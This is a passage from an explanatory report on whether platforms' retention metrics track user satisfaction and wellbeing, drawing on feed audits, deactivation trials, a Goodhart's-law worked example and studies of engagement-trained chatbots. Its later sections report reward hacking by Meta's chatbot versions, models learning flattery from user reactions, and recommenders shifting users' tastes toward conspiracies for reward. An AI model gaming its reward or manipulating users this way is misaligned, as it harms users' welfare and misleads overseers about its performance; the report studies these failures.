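Ranking by predicted engagement is one of the best-documented ways to raise return. Several platforms told the workshop that users kept on roughly chronological feeds for long periods spent much less time on the platform and came back less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. In 2020 experiments, a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues note that the normal feeds in such tests include many things besides engagement predictions, so engagement ranking doesn't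 explain the whole difference. Still, if whatever raises return also raises satisfaction, people should clearly prefer what the normal feeds show them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether they do. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

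The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about the other political side (0.17 SD).

Overall, participants liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. If ratings followed a bell curve, participants would rate a random engagement-ranked tweet above a random chronological one about 52% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when both were political.

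The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious after reading the engagement-ranked tweets. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The audit by Milli and colleagues measured engagement ranking on Twitter but didn't track whether anyone came back, and the platforms' long-running experiments didn't ask users about individual posts. None of these studies measured both return and stated satisfaction in the same people. Taken together, though, they suggest that a change can raise return a great deal while raising stated satisfaction very little. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a ranked feed also saves people the effort of scrolling to find what they want, and participants who had to rate every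 tweet didn't get that benefit.

Economists often distrust answers like these because the people giving them have nothing at stake. Unlike the students who named a price for leaving TikTok, someone who tells a researcher that they don't want angry political tweets can go back to reading them that evening. They may also be giving the answer that sounds best.

The next analysis by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to think that participants weren't just trying to sound good. For each person, the researchers built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked timeline, but it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. People who only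 wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have turned down hostility toward either side.

Stated satisfaction is also an imperfect standard for judging return. A feed that showed people exactly what they asked for might give them fewer chances to hear from those they disagree with, which some would regret on reflection. The result is tentative, since engagement ranking had already picked about half of the 20 tweets, and a platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row may have tired them.

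*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of 715 American X users in autumn 2024, suggests where the mismatch comes from. It surveyed users about their basic values, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones X's algorithm promoted tended not to match, with a correlation of −0.15.

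People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People apparently reply to things they object to. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This audit doesn't measure return either, but replies could raise it, because someone who has started an argument has a reason to come back and see who answered.

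### What longer tests found

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some keep a group of users on the old version for six months to a year to check the result. The few long tests that have become public show that the early result can be wrong.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes many quality measures from the ranking for some users | After one month, activity is higher, with about 0.4% more posts seen | After two years, activity is lower |
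| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than without the change |
| Facebook sends some users far fewer notifications | Visits fall | After a year, visits are higher |

The first two results come from the workshop paper. Here, a quality measure is a score for an item that is the same for every user, such as how likely the item is to be clickbait. The scores come from paid raters, software trained on their judgments, or simple rules, so they reflect what a company considers good, which may differ from what satisfies a particular user. The tests also measured activity and watch time rather than return itself. The two-year Facebook result comes from a journalist's book, and the YouTube result from a company engineer quoted in another.

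The notification test bears more directly on the premise because it tracked visits and satisfaction together. Weijun C., Yan Q. and colleagues (2023), in *Analytics at Meta*, describe how Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, favoring those it predicted would get top ratings in a survey. At first there seemed to be a trade-off between satisfaction and visits. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so it kept the test running for a year. Visits gradually recovered and then overtook those of other users, and satisfaction rose too. The public account, which a blogger quotes at length, gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

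The team's explanation is that fewer interruptions led people to open Facebook more often on their own. Visits attributed to notifications can also include some that would have happened anyway. Instagram's engineers noticed this with a daily digest that went mostly to active users. Many of these users would have seen the same stories without it, according to Meta (2022).

If Facebook had judged the notification change by return after two weeks, it would have rejected a change that users liked and that later made them return more often. This supports Turley's preference for measuring return over months. It also limits what we can conclude from the 14-day test in *Retentive Relevance*, because the small gain in visits could later grow or disappear.

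Companies have a motive to publish stories in which patience is rewarded and users' interests match the company's. They have much less reason to publish a test in which visits stayed high for a year while satisfaction fell. These cases therefore show that return and satisfaction can rise together in the long run, but not how often they do.

The workshop evidence on surveys is also encouraging but incomplete. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention. Other models weren't, and the results depended on how the question was worded and how the platform defined retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no "clear public evidence" on the point. Meta's later results for Reels provide some, but they don't include a retention figure.

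### How hard satisfaction is to detect

When an experiment raises return and finds no change in satisfaction, the most likely explanation may be that it could not have detected one. Two platforms at the workshop used general questions about satisfaction to evaluate changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, such as conversations between friends. This major redesign raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A later internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

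Low response rates make this worse. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and a change raises that share to 60.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 420,000 answers from each group. If one person in 50 answers, it would have to show the survey to 21 million people per group. It can count visits for every user in the test without a survey. That is a practical reason to rely on return, but a company can also end up favoring return in its decisions simply because it is easier to measure.

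Because few people answer satisfaction surveys, platforms predict the missing answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items in their rankings, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, finds that the practice is "far from pervasive." One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Meta's model for Reels also uses the main system's predictions of engagement as inputs. A platform that ranks by predicted satisfaction may therefore be using a noisy estimate of engagement, partly corrected by survey answers.

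Companies can also influence the result through the wording of a question. Participants had often found large differences between asking whether someone likes a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". They also said that a company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies demoting something controversial. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

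### A conflict between survey answers and visits

That question was at the center of a dispute at Facebook in 2020. The only detailed public account is *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a newspaper report based on an internal summary. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to answer "bad" for posts with many viewers. A team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts that scored worst.

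The demotions reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but users also opened Facebook less often, and executives watched that number closely. According to the internal summary, the results were good except for the drop in visits, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, visits and time spent didn't fall, and the company approved the change. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

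This is the clearest reported case of a platform finding that a change favored by survey answers reduced return. It is limited evidence about satisfaction, because people can enjoy a post and still think it is bad for the world. For example, someone who shares a furious rumor about a politician may be satisfied with their visit even if the rumor leaves their neighbors worse off.

The report also doesn't say how long either experiment ran or how far visits fell. If the first experiment lasted only a few weeks, visits might have recovered later, as they did when Facebook sent fewer notifications. But the loss could just as well have lasted, because the demotions took away posts that many people may have been coming back to see, whereas sending fewer notifications removed an annoyance.

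## What recommender experiments show about return and wellbeing

The second half of the third premise is that changes which raise return also improve wellbeing. Wellbeing differs from satisfaction with individual posts, since a person can be satisfied with every post they see and still be worse off after a year of seeing them. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which researchers paid people to stay off social media, but one large experiment instead changed what people saw.

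### Why comparing users doesn't settle it

Heavy users of social media tend to report somewhat lower wellbeing than light users. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022) found a small negative correlation between time spent on Facebook and wellbeing, but did not establish which caused the other. Unhappiness may lead people to use Facebook more. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, an After Babel article that takes the possible harms to teenagers seriously, notes that some researchers explain the link between heavy use and teenage depression this way.

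Suppose an app has no effect on anyone's mood. Of 1,000 people, 200 are in low spirits, and 60% of them open the app every day to distract themselves. Only 30% of the other 800 do. The daily users are then 120 people in low spirits and 240 who aren't, so a third of them are in low spirits, compared with an eighth of everyone else. Daily users are almost three times as likely to be in low spirits, even though the app didn't cause the difference. The figures would be much the same if the app cheered its daily users up a little.

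Ernala and colleagues found that, among people who thought Facebook was bad, those who spent more time on it had lower wellbeing. Beliefs made more difference to this correlation when people estimated their own time than when the researchers used Facebook's logs, so some of the correlation may come from how people answer surveys.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) checked the usual methods against an experiment. One method compared different users while adjusting for their characteristics, and the other followed the same users over time. Both gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

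### Paying people to stay away

A deactivation experiment randomly assigns some users to leave a service, so any later difference in wellbeing between the groups is probably due to leaving. The comparison also fits the definition of value as a benefit relative to what people would otherwise have done, because those who leave fill the time with something else.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

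Two of the same researchers, Allcott and Gentzkow, then helped lead a much larger trial with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about deactivation, so the two groups were less likely to answer differently because of what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Meta's researchers worked on the trial, but the company couldn't block publication.

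During the five weeks when only the deactivation groups were supposed to stay off their platform, they used it on 15–20% of days, while the control groups used theirs on about 90%. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks, on a scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index.

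| Trial | People in the analysis | What they gave up | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | Facebook for four weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | Facebook for five extra weeks | +0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | Instagram for five extra weeks | +0.041 SD |

These effects are small. Giving up Facebook would move a typical person from the middle of the emotional scale to above 52.4% of people. The gain in happiness was equivalent to about five people in every 100 moving up one step, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". It was about 22% of the average gain from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy. The Instagram result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

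Allcott and colleagues report a similar figure from the phone trial described earlier, which measured habit and self-control. Paying people to cut down raised their overall wellbeing by 0.09 SD. Most of this came from better concentration and less distraction, and the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

In the election trial, much of the time people saved went to other apps. People who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its mobile app but only about 9 fewer minutes on their phones, while those who gave up Instagram didn't detectably reduce their total app use. The Instagram result is therefore the effect of replacing Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. The gain might have been larger if the time had gone to sleep or friends.

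Averages may also hide differences between people. Women aged 18 to 24 who gave up Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. Among people who gave up Facebook, those over 35 gained more than younger people. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so the differences are tentative. Heavy users didn't gain significantly more than light users on either platform, so the trial doesn't clearly show that the platforms harm their heaviest users most.

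These users' emotional state got slightly better when they were prevented from returning. If returning had been good for it, it should have gotten worse. This is evidence against treating a high return rate as proof that a platform makes its users happier.

It doesn't directly test the third premise, though, because removing a service is different from improving it. A pub might be slightly bad for its regulars' health, yet serving better food could both attract more regulars and do them some good. To learn whether changes that raise return also raise wellbeing, researchers have to change the product and leave people free to use it.

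### Why other trials disagree

*Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* is a *meta-analysis* that combines the results of 35 experiments with 7,160 participants. Most of the experiments lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age. On a scale similar to standard deviations, restricting social media reduced depression by 0.22 and anxiety by 0.19, and increased wellbeing by 0.36. These effects are several times as large as those in the election trial. That trial can't be among the 35, because it had more than four times as many participants as all of them together.

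Other meta-analyses are less favorable. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found a significant but small effect that varied from study to study. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combines ten studies of people who gave up social media completely and reports no significant effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction.

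Individual trials vary even more. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* cites one trial in which people gave up social media for up to four weeks and were neither happier nor less lonely, and another in which limiting use to ten minutes a day for nine weeks made no difference to wellbeing. In *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan et al., 2024), people who restricted social media became more mindful but also had more negative emotions. In a trial cited by *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*, participants' wellbeing fell and they felt lonelier.

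Some trials fail because people don't do what the researchers ask. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies that asked young adults to limit social media to 30 minutes a day. Most went over the limit, and those who did cut back improved no more than people who carried on as usual.

Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. A simple trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. With 140 people in total, a difference has to reach about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant. A small trial will therefore usually fail to detect an effect as small as the one in the election trial, and any significant estimate it produces will almost certainly be too large. The seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues compared with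 their own fit this pattern. The largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a trial of 140 people, while the average, with more weight given to the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD.

Expectations matter too, because people know when they've given up social media. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* reports that symptoms of depression fell by about 25% among 295 young adults who took a week's break. But they had chosen to take the break, and the figure only compares their symptoms before and after it. Some would have felt better anyway, and some may have felt better because they expected to. Their loneliness didn't change significantly.

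The election trial is the best guide to the average effect, because it was by far the largest and its control group also deactivated. It doesn't show how deactivation affects teenagers, people who stay away for years, or people outside the United States. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to test two weeks of reduced use in 23 countries, which should help with the question of effects outside the United States.

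### What people ask to be paid

Participants in the 2018 Facebook trial asked for substantial sums to stay off the site for four weeks, but felt somewhat better when they did. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less and put a lower price on it than before. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual economic measures, which value a service by what people would need to be paid to give it up, may overstate Facebook's benefits.

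The election trial gives some idea of how many people wouldn't leave a platform for a small payment. Of the 673,388 Facebook users who clicked on the invitation, about 6% accepted $25 a week, agreed to take part and finished the first survey. Among Instagram users, the figure was about 13%. Many of the others may have just lost interest in the study, but those who wanted more than $25 a week couldn't take part. The results therefore cover only people who were willing to leave the platform for fairly little money.

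People may misjudge what they get from Facebook. An effect of 0.06 or 0.09 SD is too small for most people to notice in their own lives, where a bad week at work would mask it, so they could easily keep believing that Facebook cheers them up. Four weeks away could correct this belief, which would explain why people then used Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up. In that case, their earlier returns reflected a mistake about Facebook's value to them.

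A weakened habit would lead to almost the same behavior. Someone who has stayed off Facebook for four weeks may have lost the urge to open it, and would then want less money to stay away, even if they still think it affects them the same way. The two explanations differ in how long the change should last. A habit can build up again once a person returns, as it seemed to do after the payments ended in the phone trial, whereas someone who has learned that they don't miss Facebook should be slower to go back. Researchers could also ask people before and after a break how they expect Facebook to affect their mood. If people use it less but their answers don't change, habit is the better explanation.

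The mood questions may also be too narrow. People who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news afterwards, a loss that questions about happiness don't measure. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that leaving can also cut people off from information, support, and offline groups that expect their members to be online. A parent might get nothing but irritation from a school's Facebook group and still be right to want payment for missing its announcements. If the price people put on Facebook reflects benefits like these, return could be a better measure of value than mood. But these benefits don't explain why people put a lower price on Facebook after a break, since we would expect them to ask for more if they had missed something important.

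Finally, part of the price may compensate people for leaving while their friends stay, as it did for the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together. NYU Stern describes research that applies the same idea to teenagers, who fear losing touch with their friends if they quit. Mood scales can pick up this loss, since a person who misses invitations may well feel worse. The deactivation trials would then understate how much better people would feel if their friends left too. They could also overstate it, because friends who stayed on the platform could still pass on news to participants.

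These explanations are compatible, and the trials can't show how much each contributes. Use and price both fell after the break, so unmeasured benefits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Of the four explanations, only unmeasured benefits would make people's willingness to keep coming back a sound guide to what the platform does for them.

### People who say their use is a problem

Averages reveal little about the minority whose use is doing them serious harm. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) studied how these people behave. The researchers worked at Facebook, so they could match a survey of 20,000 users with records of their activity on the site. They looked for people who felt that Facebook was seriously affecting their sleep, work or life and that they lacked control over their use.

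These people spent more time on Facebook, particularly at night. Cheng and colleagues also found that they:

- responded to more of their notifications
- messaged their friends more often
- spent a larger share of their time looking at people's profiles, and a smaller share browsing the News Feed
- were more likely to deactivate their accounts, perhaps to manage their time better.

A count of visits would make these users look like some of Facebook's most loyal. The timing of their visits and what prompted them are more informative. A visit at two in the morning after a notification is weaker evidence of value than an unprompted one at lunchtime. Closing an account and later reopening it can also be a sign of struggling to cut back. None of these signs is enough by itself, because night-shift workers use Facebook at night, and people who message their friends a lot may just have close friends.

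The same users also rated Facebook as more valuable to them than other people did. A company that compared its retention figures with a survey about value would find that they matched, and might conclude that it was serving these users especially well. The users may be right that Facebook is valuable to them. Cheng and colleagues found that they were more likely to be going through a major life event, when contact with friends can matter a great deal and sleep and work often suffer anyway. The study compared different users, so it can't show whether Facebook caused their problems or was where they went for help.

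The definition also depends on how people see themselves. Those who reported a problem were more likely to have seen posts about phone or social media addiction. The posts may have taught them to describe their use that way, or they may have looked for the posts because they were already worried. Facebook's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) stresses that researchers have no agreed way to measure problematic use and that cultural expectations can influence people's answers. This is a fair point, although Facebook had an interest in making it.

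### Changing the feed

The closest thing to a direct test of the premise is an experiment that changes a ranking and measures both use and wellbeing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers had no access to the platforms' systems, so 9,386 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. A control group kept the normal rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives, mostly designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

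The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a standard questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm or rested, among other things. They also asked about experiences on each platform, such as whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. These answers are closer to stated satisfaction than the WHO-5 scores are.

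| Alternative ranking | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X | Experiences (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes constructive posts | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Promotes constructive posts and demotes toxic ones | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Swaps in political posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
| Swaps in political posts likely to appeal to both parties | +0.06 | −0.51 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
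| Adds news from reliable sources | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.068 | −0.016 |

None of the changes in wellbeing is distinguishable from zero. Across all five rankings, the average change was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. But on the computers where the extension ran, people spent an average of 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% less than usual) and 0.32 more on X (about 11% more).

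People who saw posts that defied stereotypes spent more time on X and did more there, such as liking and sharing posts, but reported worse experiences across the three platforms and no change in wellbeing. A team that judged this ranking by activity on X would have called it a success. Stray and colleagues suggest that reading things that contradict one's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the swaps may have removed posts people valued.

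The experiment shows that a change can make people use a platform more without making them detectably better off, but it is weak evidence that use and wellbeing are unrelated. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Giving up Facebook in the election trial saved 37 minutes a day and improved emotional state by 0.060 SD. If the benefit were proportional to time, saving 0.37 minutes a day would improve emotional state by 0.0006 SD, too little for any realistic trial to detect.

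The *content* of a feed could also affect people's wellbeing, however long they spend on it. The result is a little more informative here, because the confidence interval rules out an average gain as large as the one from giving up Facebook, although the two trials used different questions. A platform that changed its feed for everyone, on every device, might have a larger effect. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but response rates were similar in the control and treatment groups.

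Very few experiments measure return, stated satisfaction and wellbeing in the same people. The 2018 trial measured wellbeing and later use, but it took Facebook away instead of changing it. Meta's tests of short videos measured retention and survey ratings but not wellbeing. Stray and colleagues come closest. They measured wellbeing, experiences and time spent, but they don't report how often people came back. An extra two minutes a week on X could come from more visits or longer ones.

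The researchers may already have the data to check how returns relate to people's experiences and wellbeing. Their extension recorded, minute by minute, whether a participant had one of the three platforms open. They could treat a long enough gap as the end of a visit, count each participant's returns, and compare them with that person's answers about their experiences and wellbeing.

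## What happens to the link when a system is trained to raise return

The fourth premise is that serving people well remains the main way to bring them back, even after a system starts searching for other ways. The general reason to doubt this is *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down when central banks used them to steer the economy. Similarly, exam results are a worse measure of what pupils know once a school teaches only what the exam covers.

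### A worked example of Goodhart's law

Suppose that a company can choose among many *policies*, each a complete set of rules for what to show or say to users. A policy can raise return through the value it gives people (V) or through its compulsive pull (C). The pull does half as much harm as the value does good:

return = V + C

welfare = V − 0.5C

V and C vary independently across policies, each following a bell curve centered on zero, and V has a variance of 1. The company keeps the 1% of policies with the highest return. The table shows how those policies do on average, depending on how much the available policies vary in their pull.

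| Variance of C | Return | Value | Pull | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | +0.94 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.96 | 1.19 | 4.77 | −1.19 |

The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. When value (V) and pull (C) both have a variance of 1, return has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414, so the top 1% of policies have an average return of 2.665 × 1.414 = 3.77. Value and pull each account for half of that return, because they contribute in proportion to their variances. When C has a variance of 4 instead, it accounts for four-fifths of the return, and users end up worse off than if the company had picked a policy at random.

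The bottom row looks like the greatest success on a retention chart, and past data wouldn't reveal the problem either. Return and welfare have a correlation of +0.32 across all the policies in the top row, so an analyst could correctly report that policies with higher return tend to be better for people. But the correlation could fall to −0.32 if the company then gave its system new ways to create pull.

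Stricter selection magnifies the effect that selection already has on welfare, whether good or bad. If the company kept only the best policy in 10,000 instead of the top 1%, welfare would rise from 0.94 to 1.40 in the top row and fall from −1.19 to −1.77 in the bottom one. The premise therefore depends on whether a system can vary the value it provides more than the pull it exerts.

The numbers in the table are invented, and they assume that a policy's usefulness is independent of how compelling it is. If the most useful policies were also the most compelling, selecting for return would do more good than the table shows.

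### Changing what users want

In the example, users stay the same and only the policy changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study a second route, in which the system changes the users. They represent a person's tastes as a list of numbers, u, and the features of an item as another list, x. The person's engagement with the item is

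u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ + …

A recommender can raise this total by finding items that fit the person's tastes or by shifting those tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. A taste may be easier to satisfy because there is more content of that kind or because people who like that content tend to like it intensely.

Suppose a system receives an engagement reward of 0.5 for each gardening video it shows a person and 0.3 for each conspiracy video. Gardening videos don't change the person's tastes, but ten conspiracy videos make the person fascinated by conspiracies, and each one after that gives a reward of 0.9. A system that considers only the next video will show gardening. Over 100 videos, though, gardening gives a total reward of 50, while conspiracies give 84 (3 from the first ten and 81 from the rest). Any system that plans more than 15 videos ahead therefore gets more reward by changing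 the person's tastes.

Reinforcement learning for return involves this kind of planning. RLUR, which Kuaishou trained to shorten the gaps between visits, counts each gap 95% as much as the one before. Together, the later gaps count 19 times as much as the next one, so RLUR could improve its results by changing a user's tastes in a way that delayed the next visit but hastened the rest. There is no published evidence that it has done this, and it can only adjust the weights in a ranking formula.

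Carroll and colleagues tested for the effect with simulated users, whose tastes changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove the users' tastes toward a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. To judge these changes, the researchers estimated how each user's tastes would have developed under random recommendations, then measured how engaging the chosen items would have been to a user with those tastes. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting tastes.

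The experiment concerns engagement, not return, and the researchers say nobody has yet measured how much such harmful influence occurs in practice. Their standard is also deliberately cautious. If good recommendations led someone to love opera, that would count against the recommender, because the person's tastes would differ from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

A test of value that relies on users' own judgment can miss changes the system has caused in what they want. A person it has led to love conspiracy videos may sincerely say that their visits are worthwhile, and may endorse them on reflection. Only a comparison with what they wanted before, or would have come to want without the system, could reveal that it had changed the standard they judge it by.

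### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

A recommender can only choose from existing videos or posts. An assistant writes each reply for one person, so it can flatter them, remember what pleased them last time and adapt its tone. This gives it far more ways to be useful and more ways to be hard to leave. In terms of the worked example, both variances grow, and we can't tell from theory alone which grows more.

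*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Chai Research to train a chatbot for engagement. Chai's app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model tiny by current standards, and trained it further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies, on records of what users did after receiving them. For every message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the highest-scoring one.

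The researchers compared versions of a chatbot that used one of three reward models with a version that used none. They tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days. They measured retention as the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
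| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. Kuaishou's gains in next-day retention were hundreds of times smaller, but it was refining a mature product, while Chai was filtering out the worst replies of a weak model.

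The reward that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. People press the retry button when they dislike a reply, so avoiding retries is closer to satisfying users than keeping them talking is. Adding the prediction about continued conversation may have raised retention slightly more, but the difference is within the margin of error. These results mildly support the premise, because the change that looks most like better service did more to bring people back.

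The pressure was also mild. The best of four random draws from a bell curve averages about one standard deviation above the mean, while the top 1% averages 2.67. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot to maximize the reward, and the reward was based on what people did within a conversation, not whether they came back. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the goal in itself, and they didn't measure satisfaction or wellbeing in their retention test.

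### Meta's social chatbots

Meta has since applied much more pressure. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), its researchers describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing each version, the team collected new conversations, updated its reward models and trained the next version to score higher. The team tried to predict five things that users might do after a reply:

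- continue the conversation within ten minutes
- react with a "love" emoji
- react with a thumbs-up
- react with a thumbs-down
- write feedback.

None of these became the main reward. That came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team considered users' reactions too noisy and could control the quality of annotators' judgments more closely. Nie and colleagues also found several ways in which a chatbot could exploit the reactions:

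- People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer later, so a model trained on thumbs-ups prefers long answers to questions.
- People often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when pleasantries are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of reactions from others, so the model can score a reply by the type of conversation instead of its quality.
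- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the score of the latest reply.

In the end, the team used only the predictions about continuing and thumbs-ups, and only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. It did not use them in reinforcement learning, where the model would have had more opportunity to exploit them.

Meta judged each new version with a seven-day A/B test. The study's closest measure of return is *breadth*, the share of periods within the week in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. If the periods were days, someone who chatted on three days out of seven would score 43%. *Depth* is the total amount of use among people who used the characters at least once.

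Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement. The eleventh raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. As with Kuaishou's videos and Chai's longest conversations, the amount of use could grow much more than how often people came back.

The twelfth version is a measured case of Goodhart's law. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the reward model's scores without making the new version more engaging. One symptom was a surge in emojis. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats such disagreement between reward models as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below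 65%.

Limiting the reward doesn't always stop an unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis before the reward model scored the replies, so using them couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Meta noticed the failure of the twelfth version because it could compare the reward with actual engagement within a week. It had no such check on whether engagement was good for people. If later versions had raised breadth by making characters harder to give up, they would have looked like improvements on every measure that exposed the twelfth version's failure. Some of the changes probably helped users. By the fifteenth version, the share of replies in user conversations that refused a harmless request had fallen from over 20% to under 5%. But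 the researchers didn't ask users whether their conversations were worthwhile, so how much of the gains came from better service is unknown.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

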